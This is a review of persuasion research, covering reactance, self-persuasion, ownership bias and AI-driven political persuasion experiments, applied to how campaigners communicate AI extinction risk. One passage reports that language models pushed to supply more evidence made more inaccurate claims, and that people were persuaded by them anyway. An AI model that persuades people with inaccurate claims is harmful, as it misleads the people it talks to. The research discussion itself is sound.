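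*Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* notes that a message can also threaten a person's freedom to hold an attitude, to change it, or to avoid committing to any position. Many people have no settled view on AI risk, and they may resent someone who presses them for one.

Something then threatens the freedom. It could be a ban or a shortage, but communication researchers mostly study attempts at persuasion. Health campaigners can hardly avoid posing such a threat, because recommending one behaviour usually means discouraging another.

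The threat then produces reactance, which shows up as anger and counterarguing. Schumpe and Leander (2025), in *Rebels for a reason*, describe research in which reactance was stronger just before a restriction took effect than afterwards. One explanation they discuss is that people try hardest when a freedom is difficult but still possible to keep.

Finally, the person tries to restore the freedom. If a campaigner tells an office worker that she must stop using AI chatbots, the worker might open one that afternoon to prove that she can. She might also decide that chatbots are more useful than she had thought, or that the campaigner is a crank. Climate Matters' *When communication meets reactance* mentions a less direct response, in which people vote against the party they associate with climate-friendly messages. A researcher who measures only whether people follow the advice would miss some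 of these reactions.

### Measuring reactance

Because nobody can directly observe the urge to restore a freedom, James Dillard and Lijiang Shen proposed in 2005 measuring it through anger and negative thoughts, with separate questions about whether the message felt like a threat. *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video* reproduces their items. Participants say how far they agree with statements such as "The message tried to pressure me", and whether the message made them feel irritated, annoyed, aggravated or angry.

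Dillard and Shen measured negative thoughts by having participants list what they had been thinking. Because this takes a lot of work with a large sample, *Reactance to Social Authority in Entertainment-Education Media* instead used a scale on which people rate whether their thoughts were mostly unfavourable. The scale doesn't record what people objected to, so a participant who thinks "don't tell me what to believe" could give the same rating as one who thinks "why would a machine want power?"

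Dillard and Shen's intertwined model treats anger and negative thoughts as two signs of a single state, reactance. Stephen Rains tested the model in 2013 with a meta-analysis, which combined the results of 20 studies with 4,942 participants in total. *Applying reactance theory to study consumer responses to COVID restrictions* reports that he compared five models of reactance and that the intertwined model performed best.

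That result supports measuring anger and negative thoughts together, but it doesn't show that a threat to freedom caused them. Kim, Levine and Allen found that personal insults and poor arguments produce the same combination. *The Intertwined Model of Reactance for Resistance and Persuasive Boomerang* repeats their experiment on a subject where researchers could observe a boomerang effect, and both again produced that combination.

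It can be hard to tell reactance to an AI risk message from irritation at a gap in its argument. A listener who hears only the argument from the intelligence gap may be irritated that it skips the step about motives, and will then score high on the usual reactance scales. The speaker might respond by softening the tone, when it would be better to supply the missing step. Questions about whether the listener felt pressured help to separate the two reactions, though someone who just dislikes the conclusion may also say that the message tried to manipulate them.

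### What forceful wording does

In a typical experiment, some participants read advice that says "you must" and others read the same advice with "you could" or "consider". *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025), a set of meta-analyses, combines 33 studies from 2005 to 2024. Forceful wording increased anger (r = 0.21) and negative thoughts (r = 0.17). If the two groups are the same size, these correlations equal differences of about 0.43 standard deviations in anger and 0.35 in negative thoughts.

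Anger and negative thoughts in turn went with less persuasion, at r = −0.23 and r = −0.18. From these figures one can roughly estimate how much persuasion the forceful wording costs. If wording affects persuasion only by making people angry, its correlation with persuasion is the product of the two links:

0.21 × −0.23 ≈ −0.05

This corresponds to a d of about −0.1, which means a randomly chosen reader of the forceful version would be less persuaded than a randomly chosen reader of the mild version about 53% of the time. The effect through negative thoughts is even smaller, and the two effects overlap, so they can't simply be added.

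The estimate could be too high or too low. Some people may have been angry because they already disagreed with the advice, in which case anger had less effect than the correlation suggests. Forceful wording could also put people off in ways the anger questions don't measure, or persuade some of them by making the problem sound urgent.

A meta-analysis by Ma, Ebesu and Dillard found a similar pattern in personal health, including smoking and alcohol. It covered 35 studies and 10,658 participants, according to Petrova (2026) in *Forceful language makes people resist health advice*. Forceful wording made people feel their freedom was under threat. This feeling was associated with reactance, which was in turn associated with less persuasion. The link between reactance and persuasion was consistent but fairly weak, and results varied widely between experiments. Adding more forceful features to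 a message, such as exclamation marks or extra uses of "must", did not predict a stronger reaction.

Some experimenters have also used wording that few campaigners would use. *Investigating the Effects of Threatening Language, Message Framing, and Reactance* criticises an earlier organ donation study whose message opened with "Stop the denial!" and went on to describe what a reasonable person would do. People who dislike such a message may not mind a scientist calmly saying that she expects a disaster.

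Emphasizing gains instead of losses doesn't seem to reduce reactance. Climate Matters recommends stressing the benefits of climate policies for this purpose, but *Message effects on psychological reactance* found almost no difference between gain and loss messages (r = −0.02). Although that comparison includes only 12 effect sizes, it gives campaigners little reason to expect less reactance if they talk about the benefits of safe AI instead of the dangers of losing control.

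Repeating a message might be riskier. In *Unintended Effects of Risk Communication*, a survey of 507 Italian adults, people who were more tired of health messages also reported more reactance and less trust in official health information. The survey can't establish that fatigue came first, since people who resent health advice probably tire of it sooner. A campaign like ControlAI's, which wants politicians to hear about extinction at every opportunity, would benefit from finding out whether repetition causes resistance.

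### Softer requests and free choices

*Polite But Boring?* (Cox, Wester and van Berkel, 2026) compared ways for a chatbot to correct someone. The 158 participants imagined they were about to do something unwise or wasteful, such as ordering a large pizza while on a diet or watering the garden with a hose. One chatbot told them what they should and shouldn't do. A polite one asked whether they had considered an alternative, and a third pretended to let its disapproval slip before correcting itself.

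The blunt chatbot provoked more reactance than the polite one and made people less willing to follow its advice. But participants found the polite chatbot unsurprising and dull, and the one with the slips of the tongue funnier and more engaging. Readers can stop reading an essay on AI risk at any time, so a writer gains little by avoiding irritation if the essay bores them.

A speaker can also make a direct request and then remind the listener that the choice is theirs. Cox and colleagues describe work by Carpenter and Pascual in which adding "but you are free" to a direct request made it less threatening than a plain direct request or a polite one, and more people complied. This method fits Nate Soares's advice because the reminder doesn't change the blunt content. But agreeing to a request is different from accepting a frightening belief, and the reminder may work less well for beliefs.

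Giving reasons for a change can reduce resistance, even when a machine makes the change. In *Don't touch that dial*, an experiment on smart thermostats that alter a home's settings, a transparent justification lowered average negative thoughts from 2.83 to 2.44 (d of about 0.4) and anger from 1.77 to 1.49 (d of about 0.3). The size of the temperature change and the wording also affected reactance.

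Schumpe and Leander suggest offering people another way to get what they want. They describe an experiment in which people who crave excitement became less willing to support political violence after learning about a peaceful but exciting way to pursue the same cause. A campaigner who wants to halt work on superintelligence could similarly talk about narrower AI systems for medical research, so that a listener who hopes for new treatments would have less reason to defend the whole industry.

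### When people know that someone wants to persuade them

People can resist a message before it makes any demand. In 1979 Richard Petty and John Cacioppo reported that warning people that a speaker intended to persuade them made them resist more. *Receptive to an authoritative voice?* likewise notes that people feel more threatened the more strongly they sense that someone wants to correct them. Readers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* can tell from the title that the book is meant to persuade them.

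Elaine Walster and Leon Festinger had tested the opposite situation in 1962. According to a Macmillan textbook, participants listened to a recording of two graduate students who seemed to be talking in the next room. Some participants believed the speakers knew they had listeners. Others believed they were overhearing a private conversation, and this group moved further towards the speakers' opinions.

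This is the closest early experiment to a test of advocacy against discovery, but the eavesdroppers didn't work anything out for themselves, which is most of what people mean by discovery. They heard other people's opinions, as an ordinary audience does, and differed only in thinking that the speakers were unaware of them.

The textbook's explanation is that the eavesdroppers had no reason to suspect the speakers of adjusting what they said. This concerns the speakers' honesty more than the listeners' freedom, and *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* treats concern about deception as a separate motive for resisting. If honesty is what matters, a speaker can show it openly. For example, Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google gives listeners a reason to think he means what he says, even though he knows they are listening. A campaigner who staged a private conversation for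 politicians to overhear would be deceiving them, and would probably lose their trust for good if they found out.

### What the speaker asks for

In *Is it Up to Me or Them?*, Bilfinger, Brummernhenrich and Jucks (2023) gave 623 participants an online article on transport and climate change that recommended either changes in individual behaviour or new policies. The version about individual behaviour felt more threatening, provoked more counterarguing and won less support for its recommendations. Using controlling language also increased the perceived threat.

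Climate Matters summarises a 2026 follow-up experiment with participants in Germany, in which Laura Bilfinger and her colleagues also varied the speaker. Scientists or activists asked people either to change their own behaviour, for instance by taking the bus, or to support measures such as speed limits. Appeals to change individual behaviour again felt more threatening and led to anger and counterarguments. These appeals also lowered participants' ratings of the expertise, integrity and benevolence of both the scientists and the activists.

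The summary doesn't give how much trust fell. But even a small drop could matter to someone like Leticia García Martínez, who needs lawmakers to take her next call. They can be unpersuaded and still willing to talk to her again, unless her attempt to persuade them also made them doubt her honesty.

Findings from other studies conflict on whether advocacy reduces trust in the speaker. *Megastudy testing 20 information interventions to strengthen trust in climate scientists* cites an experiment by Palm, Bolsen and Kingsland in which calls for either individual or policy change made people trust climate scientists less. By contrast, van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026), in *A little bit of activism increases trust in climate scientists*, randomly assigned 1,000 Dutch respondents to read either a neutral or an advocating text about greener gardens. Respondents found the scientist who wrote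 the advocating text more credible.

The review *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists’ activism* describes a large experiment on protests against oil and gas drilling. The experiment found no evidence that scientists who joined the protests lost credibility compared with scientists who only endorsed them. It had no condition with a scientist who did neither, so it can't rule out that endorsing the protests also reduced credibility. The review also mentions a survey taken around the 2017 March for Science. American liberals thought better of scientists after the march and conservatives thought worse of them, so an average across both groups could have hidden the changes.

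The results may conflict because some requests were harder to fulfil than others. Planting a garden is a small request that most readers who like gardens would have agreed to anyway, while giving up a car is harder. This is a guess, because the experiments also differed in subject, country and wording.

Most requests about AI risk resemble policy appeals. ControlAI asks lawmakers to back regulation, and MIRI wants governments to stop frontier development. A listener can agree to either without changing their daily life. But a campaigner who asks an engineer at an AI company to resign is asking her to give up her salary, her colleagues and work she may believe in. If the climate results also apply to AI, developers should show much more reactance than the public, and campaigners who mostly argue with developers may overestimate the public's reactance.

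### Less persuasion, no persuasion and boomerangs

A message has a boomerang effect when it moves people away from the view it argues for, but people often say a message "backfired" when it only worked less well than they had hoped. Suppose that people who read nothing rate their concern about AI at 5.0 out of ten on average, and people who read a mild warning rate it at 5.5. If people who read a forceful warning average 5.3, that warning raised concern, but by less than the mild one. If they average 5.0, it had no effect on average. It had a boomerang effect only if their average falls below 5.0, to 4.7 for example.

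An experiment that compares only the mild and forceful versions can't distinguish weaker persuasion from a boomerang. The forceful version would trail by 0.2 points whether the groups averaged 5.5 and 5.3 or 5.0 and 4.8. The wording comparisons in *Message effects on psychological reactance* are between more and less forceful messages, so they can't establish a boomerang either. Petrova warns that repeated bossy advice could have the opposite of its intended effect, but the findings in her article are about weaker persuasion.

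Attempts to change behavior sometimes backfire. Schumpe and Leander cite research in which age limits made video games more attractive to the children they were meant to protect, and messages against drinking made alcohol more appealing to Americans aged 18 to 21. They also cite a study that attributes a rise in drinking among young people to a higher legal drinking age. In these cases, someone is trying to take away something people enjoy. The drinking age is also a law, not a message, and other causes may have contributed to the rise in drinking.

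In a pilot study by Schumpe, information about the harm a behaviour causes made loosely committed participants less willing to continue it, but made strongly committed participants more willing. If larger studies find the same, a warning about AI might make a curious student more cautious and a dedicated developer more determined, with little change in the average response.

Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter gave people factual corrections on political subjects, where readers might be expected to hold more firmly to a mistaken belief, and did not find widespread backfire. This is evidence against the popular idea that contradicting people usually hardens their views. It is weaker evidence about reactance, because a correction doesn't tell anyone what to do.

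Like a correction, an AI risk message contains a factual claim, though one that nobody can look up, and it often comes with a demand, like an order to stop drinking. Some participants in a survey by the research group AI Impacts lowered their estimates of the risk after reading arguments for it. They may have felt pressured or expected better arguments.

### Which freedom an AI warning threatens

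The statement "AI could cause human extinction" describes a danger but leaves listeners free to respond as they like, so reactance theory gives no particular reason to expect resistance to it. People may still resist it because it is frightening or sounds absurd. Researchers can test this by varying the danger and the request separately. *The effects of fear appeals on reactance in climate change communication*, by Bilfinger, Brummernhenrich and Jucks, describes a similar experiment, in which appeals presented a higher or lower threat and called for either individual or political solutions. An AI version could give some readers only the warning and others the same warning with a demand to stop using chatbots.

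Reactance could even help campaigners if people saw the danger itself as a threat to their freedom. In Climate Matters, Mike Farjam of the University of Hamburg suggests presenting climate change as the real threat to freedom, and climate policies as a way to protect it. The argument is easier to make about AI, since the danger campaigners describe is losing control. They could say that a few companies are making a decision for everyone else. That might make people angry with the companies instead of the speaker, but these climate experiments didn't test this version of the argument.

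Demanding that people stop using or building AI, or pressing them to agree, threatens their freedom more directly than stating an opinion does. "You must accept that this will kill us" leaves listeners less room to disagree than "I think this will kill us", though both speakers may be equally worried. The evidence for this difference comes from advice on health, climate and everyday choices. Participants in Cox and colleagues' study talked to an AI system, but about pizza and garden hoses rather than AI risk.

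Claims that AI is inevitable could provoke reactance in the other direction. If an executive announces that AI will transform every workplace and nobody can stop it, workers may want to prove the claim wrong by refusing to use AI or supporting a ban. But the theory also allows that a very persuasive claim of inevitability might leave people resigned, because those convinced they have no choice left have little reason to fight for one. The Futures Garden note that raised this possibility reported no known academic work applying the theory to messages about the future.

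Oh, Nah and Yang measured reactance to AI systems themselves in *How Autonomy of Artificial Intelligence Technology and User Agency Influence AI Perceptions*, a survey of 297 people about the AI applications they used. People who thought an application acted more autonomously felt a greater threat to their freedom and more reactance. They also found it better tailored to them, which cancelled out the damage reactance did to their attitudes. The perceived threat rose most steeply with perceived autonomy among people with a stronger sense of their own agency.

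These answers came from a survey, so they don't show that autonomy caused the reactance. They do suggest that people can resent a system's control over their choices and still like the system. Someone who feels this way about a music app might take a warning about losing control of AI more seriously because they have already lost a little control, or less seriously because they got used to the app.

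## Do people persuade themselves better than others persuade them?

People may resent a campaigner who tells them what to think, and coming up with the argument themselves avoids this. Since the 1950s, psychologists have asked people to argue for a position and then measured whether they came to believe it. They often did, sometimes more than people who only listened to the same argument. But recent experiments on political subjects suggest that giving people information changes their minds more than helping them find their own reasons. None of these experiments was designed to study AI risk.

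### Speakers who convinced themselves

In 1954 Irving Janis and Bert King had some participants give informal talks on subjects such as the meat supply and a cure for colds, while others listened. Giving a talk changed people's opinions more than listening to it did, according to *Self-Persuasion in Media Messages* (Loman, 2019), a dissertation on campaigns against drinking.

Speaking takes more concentration than listening, and that effort alone might have changed the speakers' minds. In 1956 King and Janis tested whether it mattered who had composed the speech. Participants argued against their own opinion on compulsory military service. Some improvised, while others read out a script with similar arguments. The improvisers moved further towards the view they had argued for. If the same is true of speeches about AI, a member of the House of Lords who has to improvise an answer about superintelligence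 should convince himself more than one who reads out a speech that ControlAI helped to write.

Loman offers several explanations. People pick the reasons they find most compelling. For example, a nurse asked how AI could go wrong might start with hospital equipment, while a pilot might start with autopilots. People are also less likely to notice and correct for the influence of information they came up with themselves. Their own arguments also don't threaten their freedom, so they have no cause for reactance.

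It is hard to tell which of these explanations is right, because someone who improvises a speech gets all of the advantages at once. In *The open-mindedness of the counterattitudinal role player*, Greenwald (1969) still called the effect poorly understood and listed five promising hypotheses that his research did not directly test.

Speakers may also want to look consistent. Someone who has just defended military service in front of other people might report a more favourable opinion of it to avoid seeming hypocritical. Loman points out that later researchers got similar results from people who wrote essays or lists of arguments without an audience, though someone else could usually read what they wrote.

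If people choose the arguments they like and check them less carefully than they would a stranger's, they can persuade themselves of a false claim as easily as a true one. Self-persuasion puts less pressure on people than a lecture does, but it doesn't necessarily leave them better informed.

Self-persuasion also depends on whom people are trying to convince. Briñol, McCaslin and Petty (2012), in *Self-Generated Persuasion*, compared people who argued to convince themselves with people who argued to convince someone else. Across four studies, participants who argued for a position they opposed were more persuaded when they were trying to convince themselves, while those who already agreed with the position were more persuaded when they were trying to convince another person. Briñol and his colleagues concluded that people try harder when they expect persuasion to be difficult, as they do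 when arguing themselves out of an opinion or winning someone else over to it.

On this account, a campaigner might ask someone who thinks AI risk is nonsense what would change her mind, and ask someone who is already a little worried how he would explain the risk to his brother. The campaigner would first have to find out what each person thinks. But Briñol and colleagues compared two kinds of self-persuasion, so their result can't show whether either works better than hearing a good argument from someone else.

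### Debaters who did not choose their side

People who argue for something usually agree with it already, so it is hard to tell whether arguing changed their minds. Debating competitions avoid this problem because organisers assign sides at random. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) studied debaters at four competitions, in Munich, Rotterdam, Amsterdam and London. Brunetti, Cameron and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (AER 2022)*, re-analysed the data on 473 debaters.

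In each round, the debaters learned the motion and rated how likely some factual statements about it were to be true. They then found out which side they were on, had 15 minutes to prepare with a partner, and answered again before the debate began. By then, debaters who would argue for the motion thought the statements supporting it were about 7 points more likely to be true, on a 100-point scale, than those who would argue against it. They also scored about 6 points higher on a measure of confidence in the motion.

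Brunetti and colleagues checked whether different starting beliefs explained the gap between the two sides. Adjusting for the earlier ratings reduced the gap only slightly, from 7.2 points to 6.2. They also randomly reshuffled the teams between the sides 1,000 times, and chance alone almost never produced a gap as large as the real one.

Attitudes, which were measured separately, barely differed between the sides, and the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.32). Preparing a case for 15 minutes had a clearer effect on what debaters thought was true than on what they favoured. Someone who prepared a speech on AI risk might likewise come to think a catastrophe more likely without becoming more supportive of a treaty to prevent it.

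Brunetti and colleagues also looked at each side separately. Between the two surveys, belief in the supporting statements rose by 9.3 points among debaters arguing for the motion. Among those arguing against it, belief rose by 1.5 points, which is too little to distinguish from no change. If these debaters had persuaded themselves, we would expect their belief to have fallen.

Brunetti and colleagues conclude that people persuade themselves of a motion but don't dissuade themselves. There may be a simpler explanation, because no group spent the 15 minutes without a side to prepare. If every debater had drifted 5.4 points towards the motion anyway, and preparing a side had added or subtracted 3.9 points, the results would look exactly the same:

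5.4 + 3.9 = 9.3 and 5.4 − 3.9 = 1.5

The debaters were assigned sides at random, so they can't have shifted toward their side because it had the better case. If a campaigner asked one class to prepare to argue that AI threatens humanity, and an AI company asked another to prepare to argue that it doesn't, both classes might become more convinced of the position they prepared.

The study had no group that heard someone else make the case, so it doesn't show whether people persuade themselves better than others persuade them. A good 15-minute briefing might have shifted the debaters by more than 7 points. Each debater also prepared with a partner, and some of the arguments that convinced them probably came from the partner.

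### Questions on posters

Few people will prepare a speech at a campaigner's request, but answering a question takes much less effort. *Self-Persuasion in Media Messages* (Loman, Müller and colleagues; later part of Loman's dissertation) tested whether a poster that asks a question could get people to persuade themselves. Some posters read "Why do you have to drink less alcohol?" and others read "You have to drink less alcohol!"

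In the first experiment, 131 people, mostly young women, looked at a poster for ten seconds and then spent half a minute saying aloud what they had thought. Those who saw a question gave an average of 2.0 reasons to drink less, compared with 0.3 for those who saw a statement. The question group also felt less irritated (d of about 0.5) and were less inclined to say the poster was trying to manipulate them (d of about 0.4). But the two groups did not differ in their attitudes to drinking or their intentions to cut down.

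This result fits the theory poorly, because the question produced about six times as many arguments and less annoyance, yet opinions stayed the same. Participants may have given the arguments only because they had just read a question and had a microphone in front of them, whether or not they found their own answers convincing.

The second experiment measured what people drank. Loman and colleagues invited 122 students, in pairs, to a laboratory fitted out as a bar, supposedly to judge short films. For an hour they could help themselves to free beer, wine, soft drinks and water. The wall behind the television had a poster with the question, a poster with the statement or no poster.

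| Poster | Participants | Drank any alcohol | Pure alcohol per drinker | Pure alcohol per participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 38 | 63% | 19.0 ml | 12.0 ml |
| Statement | 44 | 52% | 23.5 ml | 12.3 ml |
| None | 40 | 60% | 25.7 ml | 15.4 ml |

Neither poster had a detectable effect on whether people drank alcohol at all. Among those who did, the group that saw the question drank the equivalent of about 130 ml of beer less than the group with no poster. The difference between drinkers who saw the question and those who saw the statement is less certain. It could plausibly be luck (p = 0.095), although it just reached statistical significance once Loman and colleagues allowed for how much people had drunk the week before.

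The result also depends on excluding four participants. Loman and colleagues left out two who had found the spirits and two others, both in the question group, who had announced that they would drink as much as possible and went looking for more beer. The exclusions were sensible, but when all four people are included, none of the differences is statistically significant.

Counting only the drinkers also makes the groups harder to compare. Random assignment made the three full groups similar, but participants chose whether to drink, so the drinkers in one group may differ from those in another. When everyone is counted, people drank almost exactly the same amount on average with the question on the wall as with the statement.

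Loman and colleagues mention an experiment with smokers that had a similar pattern. Smokers who saw a television clip with questions about why smoking is bad waited longer before their next cigarette than those who saw a clip with the reasons, but the questions didn't affect whether they smoked. The wording may partly explain the result for alcohol, because the question on the poster was about drinking less rather than not drinking. That result is still weak support for the hope that a well-chosen question will lead someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made, such as calling for a halt to superintelligence.

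The statement poster didn't make people drink more than they would have without it, even though it gave an order and ended with an exclamation mark. Loman and colleagues had expected this boomerang effect.

### Stating the conclusion or leaving it out

Anyone who reads the poster's question, "Why do you have to drink less alcohol?", can tell that the person who put it up thinks people should drink less. Janis and King's speakers and the debaters also knew which position to defend and only had to find the reasons. People who want listeners to discover AI risk for themselves often want the speaker to hold back the conclusion as well as the reasons.

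Research on persuasive messages gives little support for leaving the conclusion unstated. In a 1997 meta-analysis, Daniel O'Keefe found that messages that state their conclusion persuade people more than messages that leave it implicit. If people valued a conclusion mainly because they had reached it unaided, we would expect the opposite.

One likely reason is that some listeners never reach the intended conclusion. If a speaker describes AI systems that follow instructions too literally and then stops, a listener could reasonably conclude that companies should test their products better. She has worked this out for herself and may be right, but it is not what the speaker was worried about.

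Someone who favors letting readers discover the conclusion could reply that the few who do are more deeply convinced. For example, an implicit message might raise concern by ten points in 30 out of 100 readers and have no effect on the rest, while an explicit one raises it by four points in everybody. The explicit message has the higher average gain, four points to three, but the implicit one produces 30 people who might go on to act. Comparing averages can't rule this out. Showing that the readers who reached the conclusion are strongly convinced wouldn't be enough to confirm it, because they may have been close to that view already.

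The findings on self-persuasion and on explicit conclusions are compatible. A speaker can say she thinks AI could kill everyone, then ask the listener what he thinks, including how it might happen or why it wouldn't. He still has to come up with arguments, but he doesn't have to guess her conclusion. This is closer to Nate Soares's advice than to the forum post about engineers, whose writer mentions catastrophe only near the end.

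### Helping people convince themselves

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, came close to directly comparing giving people arguments with drawing arguments out of them. They used OpenAI's language model GPT-4 to try to change the views of 1,862 Americans on immigration and 1,819 on whether teachers should bring their politics into the classroom. Anyone who already leaned one way was given arguments for the other side.

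Some participants read a single message with strong general arguments, and others read one that GPT-4 had tailored to their background and opinions. In another group, GPT-4 argued its case over six turns of conversation. The last group also had six turns, but in the form of a motivational interview, a counselling method in which the interviewer helps people find their own reasons to change. Argyle and colleagues told GPT-4 to help these participants convince themselves and not to introduce any new arguments. It seems to have followed these instructions, because its messages hardly differed whether it was steering people to the left or to the right.

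The interview was often the weakest of the four methods, although Argyle and colleagues had predicted it would work best, and it had no clear effect on opinions about immigration. The other methods moved opinions by roughly 2.5 to 4 percentage points relative to those of people who had read or chatted about board games. Neither tailoring the message nor turning it into a conversation clearly improved on the single general message.

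This is probably the most troubling result in the literature for anyone who believes that people should work things out for themselves. The two conversations used the same AI system and had the same number of turns. They differed mainly in who supplied the arguments, and having the AI supply them worked at least as well as having people come up with their own.

The conversation with the machine was brief, though, and Argyle and colleagues caution that longer or repeated conversations, or conversations with another person, might turn out differently. Someone who sees a counsellor about drinking usually has some wish to drink less, which the counsellor can build on, but a person who is content with her opinion on immigration may have no wish to change it. Argyle and colleagues also measured opinions straight afterwards, so they would have missed a benefit that appeared only later, such as conclusions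 lasting longer because people had found the reasons themselves.

The conversations may have had one other benefit. On the classroom question, participants who had talked with GPT-4, in either style, became more willing to see their opponents as reasonable and respect them. The single messages didn't have this effect, and neither did the conversations about immigration. Argyle and colleagues suggest that the effect occurred because GPT-4 often argued for tolerance in the classroom study, so the format may have had little to do with it.

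### What conversation adds

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues studied persuasion on a much larger scale. They collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 adults in the United Kingdom, who discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

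The researchers randomly assigned the AI systems one of eight instructions. The most successful was to provide plenty of facts and evidence, which moved opinion by 10.6 points. Simply telling the systems to be as persuasive as possible moved it by 8.3 points. Other instructions drew on theories about storytelling, moral values or what other people think. One used deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the other person's views at length before offering any arguments. This was less effective than simply telling the systems to be persuasive.

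Hackenburg and colleagues also counted the factual claims the AI made in each conversation. Averaged over the different instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Across all conditions, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in how persuasive the AI was.

The researchers assigned the instructions at random, but not the number of claims. An AI system instructed to give evidence may also sound more confident or stay closer to the point, which could account for some of the persuasion. But participants' reports of how much they had learned followed the same pattern, which makes it more likely that the information mattered.

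The information didn't have to be accurate to persuade people. Overall, an automated fact-checker rated 81% of the claims as accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. But the most persuasive systems became less accurate when their instructions emphasised facts. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under those instructions, compared with 78% under others. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one system to make things up, it did not become more persuasive, so falsehood itself wasn't what made the difference. It seems that a system pushed to produce more evidence starts to include bad evidence, and people who can't check it are persuaded anyway. Campaigners who follow the advice to provide more facts may also be tempted to include bad evidence.

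Unlike Argyle and colleagues, Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation was clearly more persuasive than a single message. Conversations with GPT-4o were 41% (2.9 points) more persuasive than a 200-word text, and those with the larger GPT-4.5 were 52% (3.6 points) more persuasive.

The two studies may disagree less than they seem to. All the effects in the American experiments were smaller, at around 3 points. If conversation had been 41% to 52% more persuasive in those experiments, it would have added only about 1.2 to 1.6 points, and Argyle and colleagues could not reliably detect differences below about 1.5. The British conversations also averaged seven turns and nine minutes, which leaves room for many more facts than 200 words do. If that is why they worked better, the advantage came from the facts people were given rather than from their own reasoning.

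Hackenburg and colleagues questioned some of the participants again a month later, and between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's original effect remained. A sizeable part of the change therefore lasted even though an AI system had done much of the arguing, which contradicts what people who favour discovery often assume, that only conclusions people reach themselves will last. Such conclusions might have lasted better, but the study had no group of people who reached their own conclusions to compare.

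The results don't show that listening is a poor method when a person uses it. Hackenburg and colleagues note that people may not feel that an AI system understands them, which would weaken deep canvassing in particular. They also doubt that many people would sit through a long, dense political conversation outside a paid survey. Someone talking to a friend about AI has to keep the friend interested, and asking a question will probably do that better than listing 20 facts.

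### What a newcomer to AI can produce

People need to know some arguments already if they are to persuade themselves. Most people have heard for years why they should drink less, so the students in the poster experiment could give two reasons in half a minute. Loman and colleagues warn that people who don't already know about a harm can't produce arguments against it, and that asking them to try might backfire.

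Someone new to AI risk who is asked why AI might escape human control can say that it could become cleverer than we are, or mention a film. She is much less likely to think of the way training can give a system a goal nobody intended, or the reason a system with almost any goal has to avoid being switched off. Without these steps, she can argue only from the gap in intelligence, and she may not be able to answer a sceptical friend's first question.

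The number of reasons a campaigner asks for may also matter. Loman describes research in which people found a few arguments of their own more persuasive than many, because a few come to mind easily. A student asked for five reasons to fear AI might get stuck after two and conclude from the difficulty that there isn't much to fear. An expert who can list ten without effort could easily overlook this difficulty.

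People also have to care enough to try. Loman and colleagues suggest that light drinkers may have looked at the poster, decided it was meant for someone else and stopped thinking about it. Many people could likewise leave a question about AI to the engineers. Participants in a laboratory answer because a researcher has asked them to, but nobody expects an answer from people who see the question on the street or in a social media feed.

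Even well-informed and willing people may produce arguments that don't persuade them, if the arguments rest on values they don't share. Suppose a teacher asks a student who distrusts government to explain why a campaigner wants strict regulation of AI. The student might write a fair summary about corporate greed and the need for public oversight but believe none of it, because the reasons are the campaigner's. He might find his own arguments more persuasive if the teacher asked whether a few companies should be free to risk his life. This is an inference from the idea that people persuade themselves with the reasons they find most compelling. If it is right, exercises that have people speak as someone else will work less well when that person's values are very different from their own.

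A speaker can supply the missing knowledge and still leave the listener to decide whether the evidence supports her conclusion. She could describe the AI agent that kept running to where the coin used to be, ask what might happen if a far more capable system had learned the wrong goal, and then say plainly what she fears. That is easy enough in the 45 minutes that a parliamentarian gives Leticia García Martínez, but a fifteen-second video probably leaves time only for the conclusion and one good fact.

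## Does an idea seem truer when it feels like one's own?

Self-persuasion gives people both new arguments and a sense that the conclusion is their own. To test whether that sense alone makes an idea seem truer, researchers have to give everyone the same arguments and vary only the link between the person and the idea. Several teams have done this with imaginary animals, sunscreen and word puzzles rather than AI risk.

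### A theory about aliens

In *The SPOT Effect*, Gregg, Mahadevan and Sedikides (2017) described a distant planet with two species and a theory about which one hunted the other. They asked some participants to imagine the theory was their own and told others it belonged to someone called Alex. Everyone then received the same facts one at a time, and after each fact rated how likely the theory was to be true.

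*Psychologists uncover a new self-serving bias* (Jarrett, 2017) describes a study in which participants were given seven facts about a theory that one animal preyed on another. The first few mildly supported the theory, such as the fact that the supposed predator was larger. The last few strongly contradicted it, such as a report that the supposed prey had been eating dead predators. Participants who had imagined the theory as their own held on to it more stubbornly as the evidence turned against it.

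This could have meant that people were suspicious of Alex, so in the second experiment Gregg and his colleagues compared the participant's own theory with one that belonged to nobody. People still favoured their own. The third experiment tested the researchers' explanation, which was that people think well of themselves and so expect their theories to be good. If so, people who flatter themselves most should favour their own theories most. But the preference was unrelated to four measures of self-flattery, including narcissism and claiming to know words that don't exist.

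Another possible explanation for some of the stubbornness is that participants were following the instructions. Someone who has a theory normally believes it, so participants may have taken "imagine this is your theory" as a request to act as if they believed it. Being told that Alex has a theory, or that nobody does, does not imply such a request.

Improbable Research's *Introducing the SPOT effect* (2016) reports that the effects ranged from d = 0.23 to d = 0.34. These are small by the usual convention, and Jarrett thinks the practical implications are probably limited.

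It is hard to say whether the effect would be larger or smaller for AI risk. Participants had no prior opinion about the aliens, nothing to lose by being wrong, and only a minimal connection to the theory. A student who has spent months working out why AI might escape human control, and has told her friends, has far more invested in her conclusion. But she also has views about technology, a cousin who works in it, and a steady supply of news about it, and any of these could affect her belief more than whose idea it was. Merely telling a parliamentarian "this was really your idea" would probably have very little effect.

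Not all related findings about ownership have replicated. In *Impact of ownership on liking and value*, Ziano, Yao and colleagues (2020) repeated three earlier experiments with a total of 1,312 Americans. In the first, people chose their six favourite letters of the alphabet. They picked a letter about 40% of the time if it was in their first name and 20% of the time if it wasn't, much as in the original. In the second, people again put a higher price on a bottle of wine when they imagined owning it. In the original version of the third, 60 students set much higher prices for a camera as sellers than as buyers (d = 0.99), but this difference almost disappeared in the repeat, with effects between 0.01 and 0.10.

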